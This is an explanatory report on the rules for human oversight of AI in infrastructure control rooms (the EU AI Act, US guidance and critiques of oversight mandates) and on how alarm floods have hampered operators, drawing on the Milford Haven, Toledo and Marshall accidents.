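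The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and to spot anomalies in how it runs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the remaining requirements: overseers must be enabled to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

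Infrastructure is hard to keep in a safe state after an AI system stops controlling it. Operators can switch off a system that recommends maintenance, but if they stop one that balances a grid, something else must take over at once because supply and demand keep changing. A stop button is therefore safe only if conventional control can take over reliably. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't forbid full automation, and where relevant it requires built-in limits that the system can't override. They also cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI.

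Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, here usually the owner. It must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing a high-risk system. An owner who installs an AI adviser without training and supporting the operators who oversee it would be in breach, even if the developer had provided an effective override.

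None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Less than two weeks before that date, the amending regulation moved the start for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. For high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

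Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the European Union excluded high-risk systems already on the market at the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer lawfully sells one unit before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Control-room equipment often stays in service for decades, so a grid company could run an exempt system long after the law applies to its competitors' newer ones.

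### Guidance and an inquiry in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in infrastructure. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment.

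The guidance leaves people responsible for functional safety, whatever AI system an owner installs. It recommends human approval for consequential decisions and advises against letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make safety decisions. It also advises owners to ensure that an AI system can fail or be bypassed without disrupting critical operations, and to include AI failures in their safety procedures and incident plans. It raises Bainbridge's old concern that staff who rely on automation may lose the skills they need when it fails. The guidance is voluntary, and owners face no penalty for ignoring it.

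State regulators can go further. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations and their policies and procedures for it. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission was concerned about invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittle performance, and planned to judge the utilities' procedures against accepted governance frameworks. The known uses included predicting outages, inspecting equipment and managing vegetation near power lines. The order opened an inquiry, although the trade publication's headline called it an audit.

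### Who pays

The fines show who each set of rules holds responsible. The American figures are the amounts written in the statutes, before agencies raise them for inflation.

| Rules | Who answers to the regulator | Maximum fine | What the person at the desk can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pipelines | Owner | $200,000 per violation per day, up to $2 million for a related series | No federal licence exists |
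| US grid | Grid company | $1 million per violation per day | Certification |
| US nuclear plants | Owner and licensed operators | $100,000 per violation per day | Personal licence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developer and owner | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for smaller firms) | Nothing under the Act |

Fining the company makes sense where the company controls the cause, because an operator can't buy a simulator, hire a sixth shift or redesign 700 alarms. But these rules don't prevent an employer from dismissing an operator, or a prosecutor from charging one under general criminal law, for a failure that the regulator attributes to the owner.

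The fines also do not compensate anyone who is hurt. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim from its developer without proving negligence. They will still have to show a defect, which may be difficult if the system gave poor advice and an operator accepted it.

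### Does requiring an overseer make a system safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight requirements can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies relied on people to catch bad outputs, but the research suggested that people mostly can't do this reliably. Green concluded that such policies create a false sense of security, because agencies can justify adopting flawed software by saying that a person checks it. Green also concluded that the policies shift accountability from those who chose the software to the person overseeing it, which is a concern Elish shares.

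The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists assumptions that tend to fail in practice. One is that a system will hand over control when it meets a situation beyond its abilities. Many systems can't recognise such a situation, and those that register uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the decision to a person. Another is that people with the right to override a system will do so. They may hold back because they feel less expert than the software, or because they fear the consequences of overruling it if it turns out to be right.

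Operators have good reason for that fear. An operator who shuts down a pipeline against the software's advice and finds no leak has caused a visible and expensive stoppage, while one who follows bad advice can at least point to the advice. Formal authority to stop the process does little to change this unless the owner also protects operators who use it in good faith.

The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and apply effective oversight accordingly. On that view, the Commission's draft guidelines put too much weight on an operator making the final decision.

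Both critiques draw mainly on decisions about people, such as welfare claims, exam grades and policing. Human oversight could work better in control rooms, where pressure and temperature readings give an operator independent evidence within minutes, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a benefit may never learn of the mistake. Independent protection systems can also catch what the operator misses. But an operator in an alarm flood may have two minutes to respond, while a welfare official can usually take another day over a file.

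Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the fault in these rules is that they require a human overseer but no proof that the oversight works. Green's own proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Nuclear regulation already requires something close to this when crews must demonstrate on a simulator that they can run the plant from the proposed control room. British safety guidance similarly limits the reliability that designers may assume for an operator's response to an alarm.

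The AI Act's phrase "effectively overseen" could support a demand for performance tests, but its clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of that bias. A developer might try to satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning and an hour of training, neither of which shows that operators will notice a wrong answer. Developers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance. Of the systems listed in Annex III, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric ones. Technical standards could require tests with real operators, and the content of those standards will probably matter more than the wording of Article 14.

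A useful test would have operators work through realistic faults in a simulator with an AI system set up to give wrong advice occasionally. Assessors would record how often operators caught the wrong advice and whether they did so in time to act. The results would still somewhat overstate how well operators catch errors on the job, because people expect trouble in a simulator more than they do on a quiet night shift. Logs from daily use can't replace this test. If operators accept 99% of a system's recommendations, the system may be very good or the operators may have stopped checking, and finding out which requires cases where the advice is known to be wrong.

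## Why does one fault set off hundreds of alarms?

Engineers set alarms on readings one at a time, but pipes, wires and shared supplies connect the equipment, so a fault in one place pushes readings past their limits in many others. In *Analyzing Complex Systems with Cascades Using Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks*, Bregoli, Rathsman and colleagues (2023) studied alarms from the very-low-temperature cooling plant of the European Spallation Source, a research facility in Sweden. They note that in large facilities a single issue can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms in a short time.

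### A pump stops by the river

Imagine a small chemical plant. A reactor makes a liquid and a gas, a distillation column purifies the liquid, and a compressor sends the gas to a neighbouring unit. All three depend on cooling water, which removes heat from the reactor, condenses vapour at the top of the column and cools the compressor's lubricating oil. Two pumps by the river, A and B, supply the water, and the plant needs both.

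An electrical fault trips pump A. Pump B keeps running, and the water flow drops to about 60% of normal. Vapour that can no longer condense collects in the column and raises its pressure. The reactor's controller opens its cooling valve further to make up for the lost flow, and for two minutes the temperature barely moves. Once the valve is fully open, the controller has nothing left to adjust (it has saturated), and the temperature climbs.

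Meanwhile the compressor's oil warms steadily from its usual 55°C. It passes the alarm limit of 60°C after two and a half minutes and reaches 65°C two minutes later, when protection trips the compressor. Soon afterwards protection also cuts the feed to the overheating reactor. The column gets its liquid from the reactor, so it begins to run short of liquid too.

The table lists the alarms in the order the operator sees them, with times in minutes and seconds after the pump stopped. A condition begins when a reading starts to move away from normal or a piece of equipment stops.

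| | Alarm | Condition begins | Alarm appears | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column pressure high | 0:05 | 0:25 | Limit is close to normal |
| 2 | Cooling-water pressure low | 0:01 | 0:33 | 30-second delay |
| 3 | Cooling-water flow low | 0:01 | 0:54 | Software averages the reading over a minute |
| 4 | Pump A stopped | 0:00 | 0:58 | Control system polls the pump house once a minute |
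| 5 | Compressor oil temperature high | 0:30 | 2:30 | Oil warms slowly |
| 6 | Reactor temperature high | 2:00 | 3:10 | Limit is well above normal |
| 7 | Compressor tripped | 4:30 | 4:31 | Almost none |
| 8 | Compressor outlet pressure low | 4:31 | 4:36 | Pressure takes a few seconds to fall |
| 9 | Gas flow to neighbouring unit low | 4:31 | 4:40 | Gas in the pipe keeps flowing briefly |
| 10 | Reactor feed tripped | 5:15 | 5:16 | Almost none |
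| 11 | Column feed flow low | 5:20 | 5:35 | 10-second delay |

Eleven alarms in under six minutes already count as a flood by the usual threshold, but only pump A is broken. The other ten alarms result from its failure. The compressor and the reactor are undamaged, but shutting them down to protect them disturbs whatever they supply, so each trip sets off more alarms.

The trip that stops a plant can happen far from the original fault. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant with eight controllers, 22 alarms and eleven interlocks, and let faults run with nobody intervening. In one run, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling at minute 10, and the plant stopped about thirteen minutes later. The trip came from a low level in the drum that collects the condensed liquid, because less vapour was condensing to refill it, and not from high pressure, the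 more obvious cause. A leak in the drum and a failed feed pump led to the same trip in other runs, though they took longer. A failing gas vent on the reactor led to a trip nearly three hours later, caused by too much liquid at the bottom of the column.

*LMT* (2026) describes another simulated process with a similar structure, in which abnormalities in the feed, reactor and column lead to a final group of recovery and safety-interlock alarms. A shutdown alarm is often the most urgent on the list, but it may be poor evidence of where the trouble began.

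### Why the first alarm can mislead

Pump A failed first, but its alarm is fourth on the list. The first alarm is for the column. An operator who acts on it might cut the steam that heats the column, which would lower the pressure but not restart the pump.

The column's alarm came first because its pressure responds to lost cooling within seconds and engineers had set its limit close to normal. The oil temperature began to change at about the same time but had to rise five degrees to reach its limit. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives the same two reasons, where limits are set and how fast readings change, for not treating the first alarm as the origin. *Alarming discoveries* (Hollender, Evans and colleagues, 2016), an article by staff of the control-system supplier ABB, also warns that secondary alarms may appear before the one nearest the cause.

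The remaining delays come from how the control system handles signals. Engineers gave the water-pressure alarm a 30-second delay because the pressure dips harmlessly whenever an operator switches pumps. Software averages the flow reading over a minute to smooth out noise. The real flow dropped to 60% of normal almost at once, but the average took 53 seconds to fall to the alarm limit of 65%. The control system polls the pump house once a minute and had last done so two seconds before the pump failed, so the next poll came 58 seconds after the failure.

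Sorting the alarms by time would correct their order only if the time stamps were right. Song, Reinartz and colleagues (2023), in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*, cite a warning from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, that many alarms are stamped when they reach the control room. In the example, the record would show the pump stopping at 0:58, more than half a minute after the column's pressure alarm. A clock at the pump house would fix that entry but not the others, because an alarm can't be stamped until its reading crosses the limit.

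The order of the alarms is still informative because alarms usually follow the path along which the fault spreads, as *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) points out. Some software for finding root causes relies on this. In the table, the water supply alarms come before the compressor's, which come before the neighbouring unit's. But the first minute is misleading, because its four alarms arrive in almost the reverse of the order in which their conditions began. An operator who reads those four together can work out that the water supply has failed, but one who acts on the first alone probably won't.

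### What automatic control hides

The column's alarm came first for another reason as well. Scale had been building up inside the condenser for months, and the pressure controller had masked it, in the way Bainbridge described, by opening the water valve a little further each week, from 60% to 95%. No alarm sounded during that time because the alarm was on the pressure and nobody had put one on the valve.

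When pump A tripped, the controller could open the valve only another 5%, so the valve was fully open within seconds and the pressure rose sharply. The operator faced two faults, because the condenser had already been fouled for months. With a clean condenser, the controller could have opened the valve much further, and the pump alarm would probably have appeared before the column alarm.

Vyas and Mercangöz measured this kind of masking in a simulation. When they made the cooling water 3°C warmer, the column's pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar, well within the margin of 0.35 bar before the trip, but the cooling-water valve went from about 60% open to 69%. An operator watching only the pressure would have seen nothing unusual. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore used the controllers' outputs as well as the measurements to detect faults.

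A faulty sensor can be worse, because the controller then works from a false reading. In one of their scenarios, the reactor should run at 3.0 bar, but its pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The controller closes the gas vent to raise the pressure. For the reading to return to 3.0 bar, the real pressure would have to reach 4.2 bar, which is above the 4.0 bar at which the protection system cuts the heating. A high-pressure alarm that used the same sensor would stay silent as the pressure rose.

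Compensation also makes alarms arrive close together. The reactor and the column draw on the same water, so when the supply falls, both controllers open their valves at once, and the pressure in the shared pipe drops further. While the valves still have room to open, the operator sees little change in the temperatures and pressures that matter. Once the valves reach their limits, several readings start to change within a short time. The better the controllers are at holding the process steady, the less time the operator may have between the first alarm and the first trip.

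### From eleven alarms to hundreds

The table contains one alarm for each condition, but most control rooms have more. Many of the extra alarms result from how engineers configure the alarm system, and some of them appear every day.

Many alarms come from signals that hover around a limit. Each time the reading crosses the limit, a new alarm sounds, which engineers call chattering. Wang and colleagues studied a 300-megawatt unit at a coal-fired power station in China, where one alarm sounded 105 times in an hour, never for more than two seconds. It compared the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors, so it picked up noise from all of them. Estimates of chattering's share of all alarms vary widely. The consultancy exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* puts it at around half on a typical plant. Wang and colleagues cite one range of 10% to 60% and, from a review of 75 alarm systems,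 an average of over 70%.

Duplicate sensors can raise several alarms for one problem. At the same power station, three sensors measured the temperature of the main steam, and each had its own high and low alarm. If the steam got too hot, three alarms could go off. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the three readings into one high alarm and one low alarm, which would keep the benefit of having spare sensors.

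Many limits are also fixed regardless of what the equipment is supposed to be doing. One feedwater pump at the station had alarms for flow above 560 tonnes an hour and below 50. When the water level in the boiler dropped suddenly and the control room called for more water, the high-flow alarm sounded although the pump was working as intended. Later, the low-flow alarm sounded because the pump was off. More than a hundred control loops at the station also had an alarm for switching to manual, a change that operators often make themselves.

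The operator's own response can also add to the flood of alarms. On a January night in 2014, the same unit raised 80 alarms in 13 minutes. Steam pressure was too high, and the operators at first adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction. When they realised this, they shut down two of the mills that grind the coal. The pressure fell sharply, and the boiler's water level swung so far that the protection system shut down the whole unit. Shutting down a mill always raised alarms for lost flame and low air pressure, so the correction set off new alarms just as the operators needed to watch the water level.

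The ease of adding an alarm underlies all these sources. When each alarm needed its own wiring and lamp, engineers had to justify adding it, and a process unit had perhaps 30 to 50. In software, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit. Wang and colleagues cite a plant that went from 150 alarms to 14,000 when it moved to computers.

Removing alarms is harder. In Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, the alarm consultant David Strobhar estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms on a unit nobody has reviewed either need no action or duplicate another alarm. He says staff sometimes agree that an alarm is useless but still refuse to delete it. One operator told him, "I feel better having it." The habit predates alarm software. Strobhar, who worked on the alarms at Three Mile Island after the accident, recalls that the damaged reactor had over twice as many alarms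 as its sister unit.

These sources multiply each other. To use invented figures for the example plant, suppose the compressor and reactor trips each raise 20 low-flow, low-pressure and low-level alarms instead of the few in the table. With the six earlier alarms and the two trip alarms, that makes 48. If half of those conditions have three sensors with separate alarms, the total is 96. If five of the 96 chatter and sound 20 times each, the operator receives 191 alarms. The pump A alarm, which was fourth, has long since scrolled off the screen.

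Better alarm settings would help some plants more than others. The Chinese unit averaged 119 alarms every ten minutes over a month and never had fewer than 19, so by the usual definition it was in a flood the entire time. Hollender and colleagues describe a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes over half a year, but still had regular floods of about 20 alarms in ten minutes and occasional ones of more than 100. They conclude that good limits and delays cannot prevent floods without further techniques, such as hiding alarms that a known shutdown will cause. ABB sells systems that do this, but the plant's record supports the conclusion, since its everyday settings were evidently good.

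Under the standard's definition, an alarm requires a timely response, so many consequential alarms are accurate messages that don't belong on the main alarm list at that moment. For example, the low-flow alarm on a stopped pump gives an accurate reading, and its limit may be sensible for a running pump, but the operator has nothing to do. This example is hard to reconcile with the view of Song and colleagues, who treat every alarm in such a flood as correctly set and relevant, and therefore as something operators have to understand and respond to.

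### Quieting a chattering alarm, and the cost

Engineers have two simple ways to stop an alarm from sounding repeatedly: a deadband and a delay. A deadband is a gap between the readings at which an alarm switches on and off. The City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standard*, written for the city's water system, describes two kinds of delay. An on-delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time. An off-delay lets the alarm sound at once and postpones only the message that it has cleared.

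The alarm limit for the compressor's oil temperature is 60°C. On a hot afternoon well before the pump failure, readings taken every ten seconds are 59.2, 60.3, 59.4, 60.5, 59.3, 60.8, 59.1, 60.2 and 59.0. An alarm that sounds whenever the temperature rises above the limit would sound four times in under a minute and a half, although nothing is wrong with the compressor. The next table compares the possible settings on that afternoon and on the night of the pump failure, when the oil takes two minutes to warm from the alarm limit to the trip point.

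| Setting | Alarms on the hot afternoon | Warning before the trip on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Plain limit | 4 | 2 minutes |
| 2°C deadband (on at 60, off below 58) | 1, which stays on | 2 minutes |
| 60-second off-delay | 1, which stays on | 2 minutes |
| 60-second on-delay | 0 | 1 minute |

The on-delay produces the fewest alarms that afternoon, but it halves the time the operator has to respond when the compressor really is in danger. It suits readings that jump briefly for harmless reasons. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, from a standard for industrial software, describes a motor that draws a large current for a moment as it starts. A deadband wouldn't help there, because a single brief spike would still set off the alarm.

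The real cost of an on-delay can be larger than its setting suggests, because one reading back inside the limit restarts the count. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, worked out the average. Suppose that during a fault each reading has a probability *q* of being past the limit, and that the alarm needs *n* such readings in a row. If no reading crossed the limit before the fault, their formula reduces to an average wait, counted from the first reading after the fault, of

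(1 − *q*ⁿ) ÷ (*q*ⁿ(1 − *q*)) − 1 readings.

With *q* at 0.8 and a plain limit (*n* = 1), the wait is a quarter of a reading, or 2.5 seconds if readings come every ten seconds. Requiring three in a row raises it to about 3.8 readings, or 38 seconds, compared with 20 seconds if there were no noise. The formula assumes that successive readings are independent, which is rarely true of a drifting temperature. It is therefore better for comparing settings than for predicting the delay in a particular case.

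Adnan and colleagues also count deadbands among the causes of delay. The deadband in the table adds no delay because the alarm still switches on at 60°C. It would reduce warning time if engineers made room for the gap by raising the switch-on limit to 62°C.

The width of the deadband matters more. *AutoQuiz*, a practice question from the International Society of Automation, describes a pressure gauge that reads from 0 to 100, with normal operation at 50, an alarm at 60 and noise of just under 2. A deadband of 1 is narrower than the noise, so the alarm would keep chattering. A deadband of 10 would keep the alarm on until the pressure fell below its normal value. The recommended answer is 2. Alarms that stay on after the process has recovered are called stale, and Tulsa's standard describes an easy way to create them. If a pump works between 0 and 100 psi but its gauge has a factory range of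 500, a deadband of 2% of the gauge's range is 10 psi, when the engineer probably wanted 2.

### The same problem on a grid, in seconds

In the chemical plant, the water in the pipes and the liquid in the vessels slow a fault down. An electricity grid has very little to slow one down. Power divides among all the lines according to their electrical properties, and when one line disconnects, the flows on the others change almost instantly. If three identical lines carry 300 megawatts each and one trips, the other two carry 450 each. If each is rated for 400, both are overloaded, and the loss of a second line would put all 900 megawatts on the remaining one.

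The resulting alarms come from a wide area. Alarms at both ends of the lost line show that protection equipment has operated and that circuit breakers (the switches that disconnect the line) have opened. Other lines trigger overload alarms, and substations a hundred kilometres away may trigger low-voltage alarms, because heavily loaded lines deliver power at a lower voltage. If the loss cuts off a large power station, the frequency falls across the whole connected grid within seconds.

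Automatic control hides trouble here too. Generators hold the voltage up until they reach their limits, much like the cooling valves that were already fully open. Transformers near customers adjust to restore the local voltage, which keeps up demand and therefore the load on the strained lines that supply it. An operator may see a normal voltage in a town while the network feeding it is running out of capacity.

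The order of alarms matters, but it can be hard to trust. Protection can open a breaker in about a tenth of a second, whereas control centres commonly collect readings every few seconds, so several events can happen between two updates. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) notes that a breaker opening followed by a voltage drop means something different from the same two alarms in reverse. If the breaker opened first, it may have cut off the supply. If the voltage dropped first, a fault may have pulled it down and caused protection to open the breaker. Recorders at substations can time events to the millisecond, but operators may not see those records until later.

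Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 20 alarms a second at a regional control centre of the Canadian company Hydro-Québec during a thunderstorm. Lightning can hit many lines in one storm, so this rate can't be attributed to a single fault, but it shows how many alarms a control centre may have to handle.

Alarm settings from a chemical plant would also need rethinking for a power grid. A one-minute on-delay is tolerable for an oil temperature alarm, but a grid could lose several lines in that minute. Once lines are tripping seconds apart, operators can do little to stop the sequence. They have a better chance earlier, because a moderately overloaded line may take many minutes to heat up and sag dangerously low. A few overload alarms can warn them in time to shift generation or disconnect some customers before protection disconnects the line.

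## What happened when plant operators faced too many alarms?

A flood of alarms matters only if it keeps operators from seeing or doing something that would have helped. Official investigations of three accidents, at two refineries and on an oil pipeline, give enough detail to check whether this happened. At the refineries, alarms arrived every few seconds. The pipeline's operators had far fewer alarms and had hours to discuss them, but nobody in their control room recognised the rupture for 17 hours.

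### Milford Haven, 1994: a closed valve that looked open

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm passed over the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. Lightning started a fire that forced the crude oil distillation unit to shut down. That unit fed the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company plant, where operators shut down everything except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. An explosion occurred at the plant about five hours after the storm first disrupted it.

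HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the official investigation, traces the explosion to a process vessel's outlet valve, which was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. A drum on the flare line was meant to catch stray liquid, but it couldn't handle so much, and its outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, and the vapour ignited about 110 metres away. The explosion killed nobody, but it disabled the flare, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, which they did until Tuesday evening.

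In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving.

The control system misled the operators into believing that the outlet was open, much as the indicator light had at Three Mile Island. They kept trying to run the unit, and HSE concluded that they should have shut it down.

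HSE attributed the accident to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. The company had maintained the valves and instruments inadequately and had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. HSE addressed its full report, published in 1997, to the wider industry as well as the company. It called for displays that summarise what flows in and out, and for no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

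### Toledo, 2022: twelve hours of alarms

Twenty-eight years later, another refinery pumped liquid into a vessel with a closed outlet. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the events in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

The trouble began on the evening of 19 September 2022, when a refinery operator partly closed a valve to send more water to another unit. The water level rose in a drum that separates water from naphtha, a flammable liquid used to make petrol. The refinery had recently changed the drum's level gauge. Water would spill into the naphtha at a reading of 100% on the old gauge but 69% on the new one, and nobody had told the operators. The water spilled over and disturbed the units downstream, where the pressure rose until a relief valve opened.

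On the next shift, a second relief valve began to open and close so violently that one worker compared it to a jackhammer. Outside staff radioed for permission to bypass that section. The control room agreed seven minutes later, but by then a leak had started and the outside staff couldn't reach the bypass valve. A small drain pipe then broke off and naphtha poured out, but it didn't catch fire. Operators shut down the damaged unit and bypassed a neighbouring gas plant. The crude oil unit kept running, with only one place left to send its naphtha.

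Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, which is five times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. The busiest ten minutes brought 281, roughly one every 2 seconds. A high-pressure alarm on the crude oil tower came on at 10 a.m. and stayed on for about eight hours, so it could not have alerted operators to a new problem at 5:30 p.m.

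During the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude unit or recirculating its oil without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the night shift took over without the guidance. The night shift's coordinator told investigators that they had "never seen it operate like that".

The night shift then removed all the light crude from the tower's feed, hoping to reduce the flow of naphtha. The sudden change overheated the tower, and naphtha surged into the drum.

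| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:40 p.m. | The naphtha drum reaches 89% full, having risen from 65% in under two minutes. An operator soon opens a valve to the bypassed gas plant to relieve it. |
| 6:09 | A tower in the gas plant overflows into the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and normally holds gas. |
| 6:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm appears. |
| 6:16 | The operator radios the outside crew to check the drum. |
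| 6:20 | Black smoke from a furnace shows that naphtha has reached the burners. |
| 6:27 | The coordinator orders the refinery shut down. |
| 6:39 | A gas detector near the drum shows a flammable concentration. |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites. |
| 7:04 | An operator traces the naphtha to the open valve and closes it. |

The operator who opened the valve wanted to store the excess naphtha in the idle gas plant to avoid tripping a compressor. The night shift didn't know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The closed valve made the tower fill faster, although it would probably have overflowed anyway. The night supervisor and others thought the liquid in the fuel gas drum was a solution of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas. One control-room operator considered the episode a "normal upset".

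Control room operators radioed the outside crew to drain the drum as fast as they could. The crew opened lines to the flare and the sewer, but naphtha was entering the gas plant at about 18,700 barrels a day and the flare line could take only about 9,800. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed at the drum, unbolted the cover from a maintenance valve and released the liquid onto the ground. Like their colleagues, they probably believed it was mostly water. Both died of burns from the fire.

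Despite its many alarms, the control room lacked two that the operators needed. One of the drum's level gauges was calibrated for a denser liquid, so with naphtha it stuck at about 67% and never set off the second, more urgent level alarm. When the crew opened a small valve beside this gauge, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum were empty. The gas detector's horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room.

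CSB identified the release of naphtha to the ground as the immediate cause. It listed the alarm flood as one of five contributing causes, alongside missing safeguards, the failure to shut down, poor preparation for abnormal situations and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. In 2019, naphtha had overflowed along the same route after the refinery lost steam pressure, but operators found and closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. BP added no automatic protection afterwards. Designers had earlier considered an interlock to shut the valve when the level in the tower was high, but project documents suggest that they dropped it as unnecessary.

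CSB made most of its recommendations to the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company. It asked the company to install automatic protection against overfilling, to specify when a troubled unit should be shut down, and to make clear that workers may stop unsafe work, including during alarm floods. It also asked the company to examine individual floods instead of relying on a monthly average, which can hide them. If a refinery had one alarm every ten minutes for the rest of a 30-day month, adding a day like this one would raise the average to only 1.8 per ten minutes. CSB also made recommendations to the American Petroleum Institute on overflow hazards and asked the International Society of Automation to change its alarm standard.

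### Marshall, 2010: an explanation that fitted too well

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline called Line 6B ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Corrosion and cracks had weakened the steel, which split open for more than six and a half feet. Enbridge owned the line and ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The rupture came in the last minute of a planned shutdown, when operators expect pressures to fluctuate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), describes what happened in the control room over three shifts.

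Three alarms appeared almost at once, for an invalid pressure, low pressure at the Marshall pumping station and the station's automatic shutdown. At least eight more followed within about five minutes, enough to count technically as an alarm flood. But they all came from one event, and they included a severe alarm from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. Enbridge's procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls after three such signs of a leak.

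The specialist who interpreted the leak software attributed its alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms in a pipe that isn't completely full of liquid. This is fairly common during shutdowns and restarts, and harmless on its own. The alarm cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators, but it had cleared because the pipeline had stopped. With no oil being pumped in or delivered, the software had no imbalance to detect.

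The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and new leak alarms soon appeared. A company rule required operators to stop pumping if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. They pumped for nearly an hour, partly because a shift leader relied on an unapproved draft procedure. They were pumping in about 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that the line either had drained or was leaking.

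After the line was stopped, the shift leader and a supervisor asked the specialist whether the leak alarm was valid. The specialist called it false, because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the only evidence of column separation was readings that a leak would also produce. The supervisor agreed to another attempt to start the line. It lasted about half an hour and set off more leak alarms, and at the end the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong."

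On the third shift, an operator looked through the pressure records, saw the sudden drop at Marshall and reported it. A regional manager was unconvinced and approved a third start, because nobody had phoned to report oil. People near Marshall had been calling the emergency services about a smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but those calls never reached Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a worker from a gas and electricity company phoned the control room to say that oil was running into a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture almost immediately.

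By then about 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it pumped in during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

The NTSB found that the control-room staff had performed badly as a team. The supervisor and shift leaders had in effect handed their decision to the specialist, whose job was only to say whether an alarm was valid. Enbridge had trained its operators individually and had never required the specialists, shift leaders or supervisors to requalify. Its procedures didn't require staff to rule out a leak first, and staff routinely exceeded the ten-minute limit. Nobody checked the terrain or the alarm records before accepting column separation as the explanation. The terrain around Marshall was too flat to make column separation likely, and the records showed that leak alarms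 on Line 6B were rare.

The NTSB called these organisational failures, although Enbridge had met the federal pipeline rules of the time. It asked Enbridge to train its control-room staff in teams twice a year and to make leak detection work while pipelines are starting up or shutting down. It asked the federal regulator to require team training across the industry and to extend qualification tests to everyone who takes part in operating decisions.

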